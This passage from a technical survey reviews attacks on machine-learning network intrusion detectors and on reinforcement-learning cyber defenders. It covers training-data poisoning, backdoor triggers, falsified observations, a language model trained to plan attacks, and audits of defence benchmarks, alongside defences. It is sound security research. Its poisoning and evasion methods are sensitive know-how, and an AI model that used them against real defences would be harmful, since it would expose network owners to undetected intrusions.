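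A limit on the attacker's share of traffic protects a busy site better than a quiet one. If a server receives 1,000 honest requests a day, an attacker who sends 180 more accounts for about 15% of the total. At a million honest requests a day, the attacker would need to send about 180,000. An attacker could exploit the cut-off on the false positive rate by deliberately causing false alarms, keeping updates switched off until the model is out of date. The cut-off also requires traffic that the owner knows to be harmless, because the measured false positive rate is unreliable without it.

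If a system updates the accepted distance automatically, attackers can poison that too. Kloft and Laskov noted this in the 2012 version of their paper, where they kept the distance fixed.

### Poisoning a detector on a backbone network

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a more complex detector, which looks for floods of traffic crossing an internet provider's network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic across all the links varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alert when too much traffic lies outside them.

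Suppose a network has two links, A and B, whose traffic varies independently, with a variance of 100 on A and 4 on B. The detector treats the one direction of greatest variance as normal. That direction runs along A, so a flood on B stands out. If an attacker sends bursts of extra traffic over B until its variance reaches 150, the normal direction runs along B instead, and a later flood on B looks like ordinary variation. Rubinstein and colleagues call the extra traffic chaff.

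The experiments used recordings from Abilene, a research network in the United States with 12 main sites. Each week contained 2,016 measurements, one every five minutes. The attacker added chaff to one flow during a week of training, then launched a flood along the same flow the next week. One version of the attacker knew only the current traffic on the link where the chaff entered, and added more chaff when that link was already busy. Another knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which no real attacker could know.

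They also tested an attacker who added a little more chaff each week, a method they named Boiling Frog. The detector retrained weekly and discarded anything it had flagged. The table shows the share of floods the detector missed.

| Attacker's knowledge | Duration | Extra traffic on the affected links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | – | 3.67% |
| One link | 1 week | 10% | 28% |
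| All links, including the future | 1 week | 10% | 38% |
| One link | 3 weeks | growing 5% a week | 50% |
| One link | 3 weeks | growing 15% a week | over 70% |

The gradual attack worked because each week's model had learned from the previous week's chaff. When the traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff.

The last two rows come from simulated traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of Abilene data, but the traffic in it changed so much that the detector performed inconsistently from week to week, even without an attack. They argue that failure on steady traffic is strong evidence, since steady traffic should be the easy case for a detector. On a real network, though, an attacker would also have to cope with those changes.

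The percentages also apply to single five-minute periods. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that an attacker could keep trying, but a longer flood gives the detector more chances to catch it. With a miss rate of 28%, a 15-minute flood would escape detection only about 2% of the time if the three periods were independent. Periods on the same poisoned flow are probably not independent, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

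Letting PCA keep more directions did not help, as the same researchers had already reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). Their remedy, also called ANTIDOTE, uses robust statistics, which are measures that a few extreme values can't move far. For example, if an attacker changes 14 to 100 in the list 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, the mean rises from 12 to 29 and the standard deviation from 1.6 to 40. The median stays at 12, and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) stays at 1.

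ANTIDOTE searches for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance. Its alert threshold is also based on medians, and allows for more large deviations than a normal distribution would predict. Rubinstein and colleagues report that it resisted poisoning far better than ordinary PCA on nearly all flows, and had almost the same error rates on clean traffic.

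Robust statistics fail when too much of the data is poisoned. A median can withstand changes to just under half the values, so chaff in 1,100 of a week's 2,016 measurements could move it. Adding that much chaff requires more resources and is easier to notice. Gradual poisoning is also harder to treat as outliers, because each week's additions are close to what the model learned the week before.

Some detectors resist even gradual poisoning. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik (2020) studied detectors that kept learning from sensor readings. They were autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal data and raise an alert when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Poisoning algorithms could hide only a few types and sizes of attack, and on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, they could not hide any of the ten relevant attacks. Kravchik suggests that such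 detectors for physical systems are harder to poison than image or malware classifiers. The result comes from one plant, and a better poisoning algorithm might still succeed.

### Backdoors in traffic classifiers

Gradual poisoning changes how a classifier treats every input in one region of the feature space, whereas a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. Testing the classifier on ordinary traffic therefore reveals little about the backdoor.

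Suppose an intruder controls an office printer, and the company labels all the printer's traffic as harmless. The intruder makes the printer open 12 short web connections every 30 seconds. These connections really are harmless, so the intruder doesn't have to change any labels. A classifier trained on this traffic learns that the pattern is a reliable sign of harmless traffic. Months later, malware on another machine makes the same 12 connections alongside its usual ones, and the classifier lets it through.

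Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, worked out how to choose such a pattern. Their attacker can add connections but can't alter existing ones, labels or the training software. The attacker uses a small sample of traffic like the defender's to estimate which features matter most to a classifier, then picks values for eight of these features that are easy to reach by adding traffic. The trigger is a run of real connections that comes close to producing those values. Using real connections avoids most of the impossible values that gradient methods produce.

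On recordings of a botnet in a university network, poisoning 0.1% of the training set hid up to 70% of the attacks that a gradient-boosting model trained on clean data had detected, and poisoning 1% hid 95%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed, with the F1 score falling by less than 0.04 on average. A neural network was somewhat harder to fool. The attacker didn't need to query the defender's model, because a decision tree trained on the sample chose features at least as well as a method that relied on queries.

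A poisoning rate of 0.1% can be easy to achieve. In a training set of a million 30-second windows, that is 1,000 windows, which one machine produces in a little over eight hours.

The same poisoning attack was much less effective when an autoencoder computed the features from blocks of 100 connections. It hid only 6.6% of attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 63% at a rate of 10%. The trigger also filled half of each block. Learned features are therefore a partial defence, although Severi and colleagues designed the attack for ordinary statistics and did not adapt it much to the autoencoder.

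Severi and colleagues tried to detect the poisoned records directly with a standard anomaly detector trained on clean data, but it was ineffective, with an F1 score below 0.02. By their measure, the poisoned training data also differed less from the clean training data than harmless traffic differed from one recording to another.

A live attack might be less reliable. If a trigger straddles two 30-second windows, the classifier may receive half of it in each. One version of the attack generates artificial connections that blend in with the rest, and some of these might be impossible under the rules of TCP, the protocol that most web traffic uses. The attacker also had a large sample, 15% of the recording that supplied the test data.

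A simple countermeasure is to limit how many training records can come from one machine. With a limit of 100 windows per machine, the intruder in the example would need ten printers. But the limit would discard a lot of legitimate data from busy servers, and a botnet inside the network could get around it.

### Detectors that many devices train together

Some detectors use federated learning to learn from many customers' devices without collecting the raw records. Each device computes an update from its own activity, and a server combines the updates into one shared model. An attacker who controls a device can submit any update, whether or not the device's activity would produce it. If the server averages the updates, and 99 devices submit 0 for a value while one submits 50, the average is 0.5.

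F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes attacks on a shared detector that learns how often one program starts another and treats rare combinations as suspicious. One attack submits negative values, which the server can easily recognise and reject. Another adds many rare combinations unrelated to the planned intrusion. Suppose the detector knows 1,000 combinations and flags the rarest 1%, and the intruder's combination is the eighth rarest. If one device adds 100 even rarer ones, the detector flags the rarest 11 of 1,100 and misses the intruder's, which is now the 108th rarest. Goyal and colleagues used much the same trick to fill ProvDetector's list of rare paths.

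One approach F-Secure considers is for the server to inspect each device's contribution and discard any that look poisoned. But an honest device can also look unusual. A programmer's laptop may run dozens of tools that no other machine has, and if the server discards its contribution, the shared model will treat those tools as suspicious. Some federated systems also encrypt the individual updates for privacy, so the server can read only their total and cannot inspect each one.

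Another option is to take the median of the updates, which would stay at 0 in the example with 100 devices. The attacker would then need to control about half the devices, which is difficult if each one belongs to a paying customer but easy if anyone can register a thousand virtual machines.

### Poisoned examples without retraining

Tabular foundation models remove the training step that earlier attacks relied on. Developers train such a model once on a large number of tables. To classify a network flow, the user gives the model the flow and a set of labelled examples, called the context. The model classifies the flow using these examples, without changing its weights. An attacker who can edit the stored examples can therefore change the next verdict.

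Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two of these models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with contexts of 2,000 flows. They planted a backdoor by setting a few features of some examples to an extreme value and labelling them harmless. On CIC-IDS2017, ten poisoned examples made TabPFN-2.5 miss 95.9% of attacks that carried the trigger and TabICL miss 99.7%. With 40 poisoned examples, both models missed every attack that carried the trigger. Even when a fifth of the context was poisoned, accuracy on ordinary flows stayed above 99.8%.

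Changing labels without adding a trigger had much less effect. With 10% of the labels corrupted, both models were still more than 99% accurate. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was 98.9% accurate and TabICL 88.2%, with wide variation between runs.

The weakest attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled flows went into the context. Nassiri and colleagues had this attacker favour harmless flows that resembled attacks and attacks that resembled harmless flows, expecting this to blur the boundary between them. The selection made no consistent difference, even when these flows filled a fifth of the context. They tried only this way of choosing flows, and both datasets were so easy that all the models scored above 99% before the attack. Such an attack might have more effect on a harder dataset.

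The study also included XGBoost, which missed none of the attacks with the trigger. The researchers trained it only on clean data, however, so this result doesn't show that XGBoost is safer. They cite other work in which backdoors succeeded against XGBoost.

The main trigger raised features to ten standard deviations above their averages. A range check would catch many such values, but it would also reject some genuine large transfers because network traffic has a long tail. The researchers did not test whether anyone could send traffic with these feature values.

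Nassiri and colleagues recommend treating the context as security-sensitive data and checking where its examples came from. An owner could keep a signed copy, restrict who can edit it, and record who labelled each example. Recovery is simpler than with a trained model, since replacing the examples removes the backdoor. These controls don't help if the system adds new examples automatically and uses its own verdicts as labels, because an attack it missed would enter the context properly signed and labelled as harmless.

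### Who can supply the data or the labels

Detectors that learn without labels are the easiest for an outsider to poison. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in an earlier paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared the backbone detector with an email filter, SpamBayes. The backbone detector learned from whatever crossed the network, so anyone who could add traffic could influence it, whereas SpamBayes learned from messages its users had sorted. An attacker would struggle to get users to file an advertisement as legitimate mail, but they will readily mark a strange message as spam.

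Rubinstein's thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, describes an attack on a spam filter that used messages full of ordinary words. Users would correctly mark these messages as spam, and the filter learned to distrust those words. When such messages made up 1% of the training set, the false positive rate rose to 40%. A user who loses that much legitimate mail may well turn the filter off.

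Malware classifiers are also vulnerable because their owners often collect samples from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers can contribute to both, although they can rarely reach the training database itself. The 2006 attack on worm signatures used this kind of access. The attacker added meaningless patterns to real worms, and the system included the patterns in its signatures, so later worms without them escaped detection. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) credits the 2006 work with first suggesting that an attacker doesn't need to control the labels.

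Attacks that require false labels, such as the backdoor in Nassiri and colleagues' experiment, need an insider, a stolen analyst account or control of the labelling software. Poisoning the rewards from which a defender learns how to respond requires similar access.

Data sanitisation, which removes suspicious records before training, can be used against all these routes. One method trains small models on data from separate periods and removes records that most of them classify as abnormal. It works well against a burst of poison on one day, but an attack that lasts for months affects every period. *SAGE* (2026) instead checks records for similarity to verified examples. Someone has to verify those examples, and poison made from harmless connections may resemble them closely.

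Sanitisation also removes harmless data. Suppose a training set has a million records, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly discards 2% of the rest. It removes 900 poisoned records and about 20,000 harmless ones. Severi and colleagues cite early work on malware detectors that found this kind of trade-off. The harmless records a filter discards are likely to be the unusual ones, such as those from an annual backup or a new application, and a detector trained without them will raise an alert the next time that activity occurs.

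## Misleading a policy that chooses defensive responses

Some research systems use a learned policy to choose how to respond to an attack. For example, a policy might watch an office network and act once a minute. It can isolate a host, restore one from a clean copy, move an important server to another machine, or wait. Isolating a host cuts off whoever is using it, and restoring one takes it out of service for a while. Waiting does no harm unless an intruder is spreading.

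Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the highest total reward. If r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second and so on, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Many methods learn a value Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. The policy then takes the action with the highest value. The traffic detector trained by reinforcement learning had a γ of almost zero, but a defender that acts on a network needs one close to 1, because the main benefit of isolating a host now is that the intruder can't use it to reach other hosts later.

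### Acting on altered readings

Suppose the defender observes a list of hosts, each marked clean or compromised. In the current state, it values isolating a certain host at 5.0 and waiting at 4.6, so it isolates the host. An attacker then falsifies one reading so that a compromised host appears clean. With the altered list, the values become 4.4 for isolating and 4.5 for waiting, so the defender waits. The network hasn't changed, so isolating is still worth 5.0 and waiting 4.6, and the false reading has led the defender to choose an action worth 0.4 less.

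Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, use the standard formal model of this situation, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At step t the true state is sₜ. The attacker replaces it with an observation s̃ₜ from a permitted set B(sₜ), and the policy π acts on the replacement:

s̃ₜ ∈ B(sₜ), aₜ = π(s̃ₜ)

The reward and the next state still depend on the true state sₜ and the action aₜ, so the attacker can do harm only by getting the policy to choose a worse action.

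The permitted set limits the attacker, as the budget ε does in attacks on classifiers. For numerical readings, it usually contains every reading within ε of the true one. For a list of 100 hosts, it might contain every list with at most one wrong entry, which gives the attacker 101 observations to choose from, including the true one. Allowing up to two wrong entries raises the number to 5,051.

The attacker wants to minimize the defender's total reward over an episode. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that when the policy is fixed, minimizing this reward is a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a false observation as its action, and earns whatever the defender loses. Anyone with a copy of the policy and a simulator can train such an attacker.

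### How errors accumulate

The loss in the example is 0.4 if the defender returns to the best action a minute later. An attacker who keeps falsifying the reading can do much more damage.

Suppose the defender loses 1 point a minute for each compromised host. While the defender waits, the intruder takes over one more host a minute. Once the defender acts, the spread stops and the defender restores one host a minute. If it acts at once against an intruder who holds one host, the total loss is 1. If it wrongly waits for a minute, it has two hosts to restore and the total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Two wrong waits bring the total to 9, and three bring it to 16. Each wait adds more than the one before (3 points, then 5, then 7), although the attacker falsifies only one reading each time. The errors may also put the network into states that were rare in training, where the learned values are least reliable.

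Making a policy less sensitive to small changes is only a partial remedy. Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate this with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The narrow bridge is the better choice when the view is clear, but the wide one is safer in fog. A policy that ignored small changes in its readings would still take the narrow bridge in fog. A network defender with unreliable readings might likewise do better to isolate a whole department than to try to pick out one host.

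### Falsifying readings during training

Early experiments on network defence attacked the policy while it was still learning. In 2018, Yi Han and colleagues trained a defender for a software-defined network, in which a central controller can reconfigure every connection. Two kinds of poisoning led the defender to make worse decisions and lose much more of the network. The attacker could observe the whole network, which is unlikely in practice. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) removed this assumption.

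The emulated network had 100 nodes and 172 links. An intruder started from a few compromised nodes and tried to reach a critical server. At each step, the defender could isolate and patch one node, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. Its reward rose with the number of nodes that could still reach the server, and it received a penalty of −1 if the intruder took the server. The intruder knew only part of the network, either 34 nodes or 51, and could spread only along known links. Without tampering, the best policy isolated four nodes in the 34-node case and saved 92 of the 100. In the 51-node case, it isolated five and saved 82.

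The attacker falsified the defender's record of the network after each action. It couldn't follow a gradient because each reading was either "compromised" or "not compromised", so it tried changing one node at a time and kept the changes that most reduced the value of the best action. It could add at most two false positives (clean nodes reported as compromised) and two false negatives at each training step. Han and colleagues also tried random changes and tampering with rewards, but found both less effective.

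The attacker had no access to the defender's model, so it trained a surrogate on the part of the network it knew. The surrogate used double deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The false readings the attacker chose using this surrogate also misled a defender trained with A3C, which learns the probability of each action directly. Keeping the algorithm secret therefore gives little protection. The attacks generally did more damage when the attacker knew 51 nodes, probably because the surrogate was closer to the real defender. In the most powerful version, the attacker took the server in almost every run.

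In the restricted version, the attacker could falsify only ten particular nodes, eight as false positives and two as false negatives. Han and colleagues picked these nodes by first running the attack without restrictions and noting which ones it chose most often, so a real attacker who happened to control ten nodes would probably control less useful ones. The experiment also assumed that the attacker could alter the records the defender was learning from.

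Han and colleagues defend against the attack by trying to reverse it. For each record, they search for the corrections that most increase the value of the action that currently looks best, then train on the corrected record. In the earlier example, the altered list makes waiting look best, with a value of 4.5. Correcting the false reading raises that value to 4.6. If no other correction raises it further, the method recovers the true list, and isolating is again the best action, at 5.0.

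With this correction, the intruder took the server in less than 30% of runs on average, down from almost 100%. The correction worked even when the defender assumed the wrong number of false readings. When there was no attack, it usually did no harm, though sometimes the defender saved one node fewer. But the defender doesn't know which nodes the attacker can falsify, so it has to check all 100 at every step, ten times as many as the attacker does. Han and colleagues say that this slows training significantly. They tested the method against the attack it was designed to reverse, not against an attacker who knew about the correction and adapted to it.

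### Shaping what the defender observes

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), from the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency, objected to experiments of this kind. They argued that a network defender gets its observations from logs, databases and traffic records, which cryptography can protect against alteration. An intruder who could still rewrite these records would already be so powerful that they would gain little by fooling the policy.

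The paper answers this objection by arguing that an attacker can influence the observations without touching the records. An intruder on a compromised host can copy files, log in to other machines or make ordinary users' programs fail, and the logs will record these events accurately. A signature can prove that nobody altered a log entry, but not that the file transfer it records had an honest purpose. This attack doesn't quite fit the formal model, because the extra transfers really happen and so change the true state as well.

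The attacker has to choose a misleading observation and then find actions on the network that would produce it. The second step is the inverse feature-mapping problem again, with a sequence of actions in place of packets. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose solving it with a probabilistic program that estimates the actions most likely to have led to a given observation.

One demonstration of the threat used a network of 10 hosts and a training framework called FARLAND. The defender learned from counts of events such as file transfers, logins and failed requests. It could isolate a host or move it to a decoy network. With the best settings tried, it learned to let the intruder steal a fake file from the decoy network. When the intruder also imitated ordinary users' actions, a defender trained in the same way failed to learn a useful policy, and the intruder usually stole the real file. The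 demonstration covered one small network and one learning algorithm, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often.

*The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, tested the idea against a defender that had finished training. The test used the second CAGE Challenge, one of a series of public benchmarks for automated network defence. The simulated network has 13 hosts, and the attacker tries to take an operational server offline. The benchmark supplies two scripted attackers, one that heads straight for the server and one that explores the network first. A defender that performed well against both then faced an attacker trained to beat it.

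This attacker could not alter the defender's observations or read its internal values. It could take only actions that the simulator allowed. For example, it had to scan a host before exploiting it. The defender's ability to protect the server still fell by more than 40%. Meijer assumed that companies might buy a trained defender and install it unchanged. An attacker could then buy the same product and practise on it, so training against one fixed policy is plausible.

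In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to plan attacks. The model read a summary of earlier attempts and proposed a complete strategy. A second language model turned the strategy into a program, which ran against a trained defender in a simulator. Training then adjusted the planner to favour strategies that had done better than others in the same batch. The programs could not read hidden information, such as which hosts were decoys, but some learned to avoid decoys anyway.

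These attackers worsened the scores of four defenders by an average of 628% on the fourth CAGE Challenge. Scores on this benchmark are negative, so a loss can exceed 100%. For example, a drop from −200 to −1,456 would be a 628% loss. In CyberWheel, another simulator, a defender lost more than 99% of its reward.

We can't determine from Meijer's 40% or the 628% how much of the damage came from deception. An attacker can lower the defender's score by creating misleading observations or by moving faster. One way to separate these effects would be to replay the same attack while giving the defender the true state of every host. If the defender then performed well, the misleading observations caused the damage.

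### Training policies to withstand attack

Scripted attackers behave predictably, so defenders trained only against them may have weaknesses that a learned attacker can find. One remedy is to train against learned attackers. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, October 2024) reported a method from BAE Systems that trains successive generations of attackers and defenders, then mixes several defenders at random in proportions that minimize the attacker's gain. The researchers measured exploitability, the amount an attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to the best ones it can find against the defender. On the second CAGE Challenge, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50, meaning that the search no longer found any better tactics, though a better search might. In PrimAITE, another network simulator, exploitability fell by 81%.

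*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) considers attackers that gain new abilities after the defender's training has ended. Its method first trains attackers to use new actions, such as denial of service and stealthier exploits, and then adapts the defender to them. Like the BAE Systems method, this one addresses network defence directly.

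Training against learned attackers takes a lot of computation. The usual approach trains the agent and the attacker in turn, which doubles the number of simulated steps. Molina-Markham and colleagues found that one game on an emulated 10-host network took about 10 minutes, and one of their training runs needed about 120,000 games. Played one after another, those games would take more than two years, so researchers train mostly in faster, less realistic simulators. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra steps by working out the attacker's values from the agent's own, with the sign reversed, but they developed this method for control tasks, not cyber defence. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, also lists the amount of computation among the field's open problems, along with defences that fail to carry over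 to new conditions.

Another approach changes how the policy chooses its actions. Venkatesh and colleagues studied an agent that keeps a list of every possible true state consistent with its past observations and actions. For each action, it finds the lowest value across those states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

In the earlier example, suppose the defender receives the false list and considers two possibilities. If the list is true, isolating has a value of 4.4 and waiting 4.5. If one host is falsely marked clean, the values are 5.0 and 4.6. The lowest value is 4.4 for isolating and 4.5 for waiting, so the defender still waits. Now suppose it also considers a third possibility, in which the intruder is about to reach the server and the values are 4.0 for isolating and 1.0 for waiting. These are now the lowest values, so the defender isolates the host. This caution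 would also lead it to isolate the host if the list were true and nobody were attacking.

Venkatesh and colleagues measured that loss on two versions of GridWorld, in which an agent crosses a small map to reach a goal, and on CartPole, in which it balances a pole. Higher scores are better.

| Task and condition | Ordinary agent | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 25 squares, no attack | 7.4 | −687 |
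| GridWorld, 25 squares, worst of 22 conditions | −969 | −744 |
| GridWorld, continuous, no attack | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| GridWorld, continuous, attack matched to the agent | −20.8 | 2.0 |
| CartPole, no attack | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole, search for damaging readings | 300 | 459 |

On the continuous map, the rule gave good protection with little downside. On the 25-square map, a false reading could shift the agent's apparent position by a whole square, and the rule made the agent so cautious that it often wandered until time ran out. In 268 of 500 training runs, the agent's worst result came when there was no attacker. Most of the protection came from applying the rule during use, so training with it and then switching to a rule that needs less computation would lose most of that protection.

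These results are unlikely to carry over directly to networks. With 100 hosts and up to four false readings, one observation could be consistent with about 4.1 million true states. Earlier observations would rule out many of them, but only if the defender had a good model of how an intruder spreads.

Certified policies come with a mathematical guarantee. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, add random noise to each observation, an extension of randomised smoothing from single inputs to whole episodes. This gives a lower limit on the average return against any attack within a total budget τ:

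√(‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_T₋₁‖²) ≤ τ

Here δₜ is the change to the observation at step t, and T is the number of steps. Suppose a policy reaches a certain return in at least 90% of noisy runs. If τ equals the standard deviation of the noise, the policy will still reach that return in at least 61% of runs under attack. If τ is twice as large, the guarantee falls to 24%. Wang and colleagues' training method guaranteed an average return up to twice that of earlier methods, but they worked on general tasks such as games, not cyber defence.

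The budget is poorly suited to readings that are either 0 or 1. Flipping one reading is a change of size 1, so four false readings in one step use a budget of 2, and four in each of 25 steps use a budget of 10. Keeping the 61% guarantee would then require noise with a standard deviation of 10, which would make the readings useless.

Policies can also contain backdoors. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for the moment when a trigger activates one. The method fits a statistical model to the agent's recorded behaviour in a clean environment, then scores each new step by the model's uncertainty about it. The trigger can be a pattern in the observation or a particular action by an opponent, which is closer to what an intruder on a network could do. Across seven games, the average detection score was about 0.86 for both types of trigger, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Guo and Huang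 did not test the method on network defence, where clean behaviour may be hard to record and concept drift would make ordinary behaviour look unfamiliar.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Most of the evidence about learned network defenders comes from simulators, whose scores can miss part of what happened. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how many simulators compute the reward at the end of each step, after the attacker and then the defender have moved. If the attacker raises the number of compromised hosts from two to three and the defender then restores one, the score records two. Bates and colleagues instead count the highest number at any point in the step, which here is three.

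They used this measure to compare reward designs in the second CAGE Challenge and in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator. The usual designs combine many penalties for compromised hosts and for certain actions. In Yawning Titan, the defenders that performed best on average were trained with a much simpler reward, +1 when no host was compromised and −1 when all of them were. A defender's reward can therefore give it weaknesses even when no attacker tries to mislead it.

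*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the fourth CAGE Challenge, is the most detailed check of a benchmark. It reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. The audit reproduced both defenders' published scores to within the expected variation, then examined what makes up those scores.

Restoring a host takes five steps in this simulator. If a defender orders another restoration before the first has finished, the simulator silently discards the order but still deducts a point. A defender that ordered a restoration at each of the five steps would lose five points for one restoration. The benchmark's published reward tables don't list this deduction, and the standard observation doesn't show whether the defender is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their software checks whether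 the defender is busy before it acts.

An experiment by Rice and colleagues shows how misleading the score can be. They wrote a rule that used the true state of the network to restore only compromised hosts. It ordered about 402 restorations per episode, of which the simulator carried out 74, and it scored 333 points below KEEP. When the rule waited until the defender was free, the simulator carried out the same actions, but the score was statistically indistinguishable from KEEP's.

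Each order lowers the score by one point, even if the simulator carries it out. The table shows how much this penalty matters under the benchmark's usual attacker and under a harsher one that Rice and colleagues designed.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score, usual attacker | −187 | −136 |
| Restorations ordered per episode | 77.5 | 37.2 |
| Share of loss from the restoration charge | 41.4% | 27.3% |
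| Score, harsher attacker | −1,116 | −843 |
| Share of loss from the charge, harsher attacker | 6.6% | 4.9% |

Against the usual attacker, H-MARL Expert leads by about 51 points, 40 of which come from the penalty for restoring hosts. Its lead therefore mostly reflects how often the two defenders restore hosts, and is weak evidence about which one keeps intruders out better.

Chance also affects the scores. KEEP picks its actions at random according to learned probabilities, and the benchmark's evaluation script doesn't make those choices repeatable. These random choices account for 88.9% of the variation between episodes. Two runs of the same defender, each averaged over the same 100 episodes, differed by as much as 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the public leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. Retraining adds more variation. Three new versions of KEEP, trained from different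 random starting points with some faults in the training software repaired, averaged −317, −219 and −190.

These problems weaken claims based on small differences, but they can't explain the collapse that Masukawa and colleagues reported. In the audit, both defenders lost about six times as much against the harsher attacker, a far larger increase than chance or the restoration penalty could produce. Rice and colleagues set this attacker's behaviour by hand, without a language model or any search. It used the same actions as the usual attacker, but exploited hosts more readily, gained full control of them faster and spent more time doing damage. So a defender can fail badly against an unfamiliar attacker that isn't trying to deceive it.

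Better information would have prevented most of the damage. When Rice and colleagues added a rule that used the true state to order extra restorations, KEEP's score against the harsher attacker improved from −1,116 to −328. The policy's actions were adequate, but it often lacked the information to choose the right hosts for them. That information is therefore a good target for an attacker who can degrade it.

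All of this evidence comes from simulations and small emulated networks. Companies already use automated responses that isolate or restore a machine when a fixed signature appears, but Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

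## Whether these attacks work outside the laboratory

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on recorded data or in simulators, often with more knowledge or access than a real intruder would have. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that such attacks are rarely feasible against a working network intrusion detection system. They accept that evasion could do harm, but say that an outsider must solve several hard problems at once and that most published attacks rely on assumptions that remove some of those problems.

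### What an outsider would need

elShehaby and Matrawy set out the argument as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath. Some conditions are alternatives, while others must all hold together. The goal here is to evade the NIDS, and the attacker can change either the features or the packets.

To change the features directly, an attacker must have access to the feature values inside the detection system, know which features the system uses, and have up-to-date knowledge of the model. An insider could supply that knowledge. Otherwise, the attacker could guess the features from popular datasets and learn about the model by querying it, watching for signs such as slower responses, or training a surrogate on similar data. elShehaby and Matrawy consider such attacks highly impractical because an outsider can't reach the feature values.

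Attackers can get at packets more easily than features, since they control their own traffic. But the altered packets must obey the protocol, still carry out the attack and produce the right features, so the attacker needs nearly all the knowledge required to change the features directly. For example, padding packets to change their average size won't affect the score if the detector doesn't use packet size. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a 2023 survey by He and colleagues, which found that published work on these attacks doesn't thoroughly check whether the altered traffic still does harm.

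Suppose an attacker must guess the features, build a good surrogate and keep the altered attack working, with a 50% chance of doing each. If these chances are independent, the plan succeeds one time in eight. An attacker with three independent plans like this has a 33% chance that at least one works. elShehaby and Matrawy's tree marks the conditions they doubt, which shows where an attack could fail, but they don't estimate how often it would.

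They also argue that an intruder with enough access to query the detector is no longer a machine learning problem. This seems too strong. Someone who steals an analyst's password may be able to read alerts but not switch the detector off. That person could vary an attack until the alerts stop, without needing gradients, although each failed attempt would raise an alert that the analyst's colleagues might notice.

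### Three partly feasible routes

elShehaby and Matrawy identify three ways in which an outsider might succeed, and find a catch in each.

The simplest method is to change traffic blindly. In a 2024 study by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, infected machines inside an organisation added between 1 and 100 random bytes to some of their packets and corrected the checksums. But blind changes can have no measurable effect, or make an attack easier to detect. They worked well in Galli and colleagues' tests on industrial traffic, but that traffic is unusually regular.

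Another route is the side-channel method of Ennaji and colleagues, in which the attacker looks for signs that the detector is working harder. elShehaby and Matrawy object that these signs also vary with network load and hardware, and that the attacker must stay in the network long enough to risk discovery. They still classify the method as a practical attack on packets. That classification is generous because the experiment changed only feature values.

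The attacker's remaining option is to train a surrogate model, as in Adv-Bot, which disguises botnet traffic. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, Adv-Bot assumes the attacker has half of the target's training data. An intruder who records traffic on a few infected machines would not get that much, and the recordings would not include the defender's labels.

### What daily retraining changes

A surrogate also goes out of date when the defender retrains the model. To measure the effect, elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors, a fully connected neural network, a CNN and a linear support vector machine (SVM), on 50 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The SVM adds up weighted features, as the toy detector does. They retrained each detector daily for three days on a random sample of all the data so far. The retraining data contained no altered flows.

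elShehaby and Matrawy gave an attacker white-box access to the first day's model and let it change the model's input features directly with FGSM, PGD or BIM. They tested these attacks on that model, then used its gradients to attack the versions retrained one and two days later. The table shows the results for PGD.

| Model | Measure | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
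| Neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
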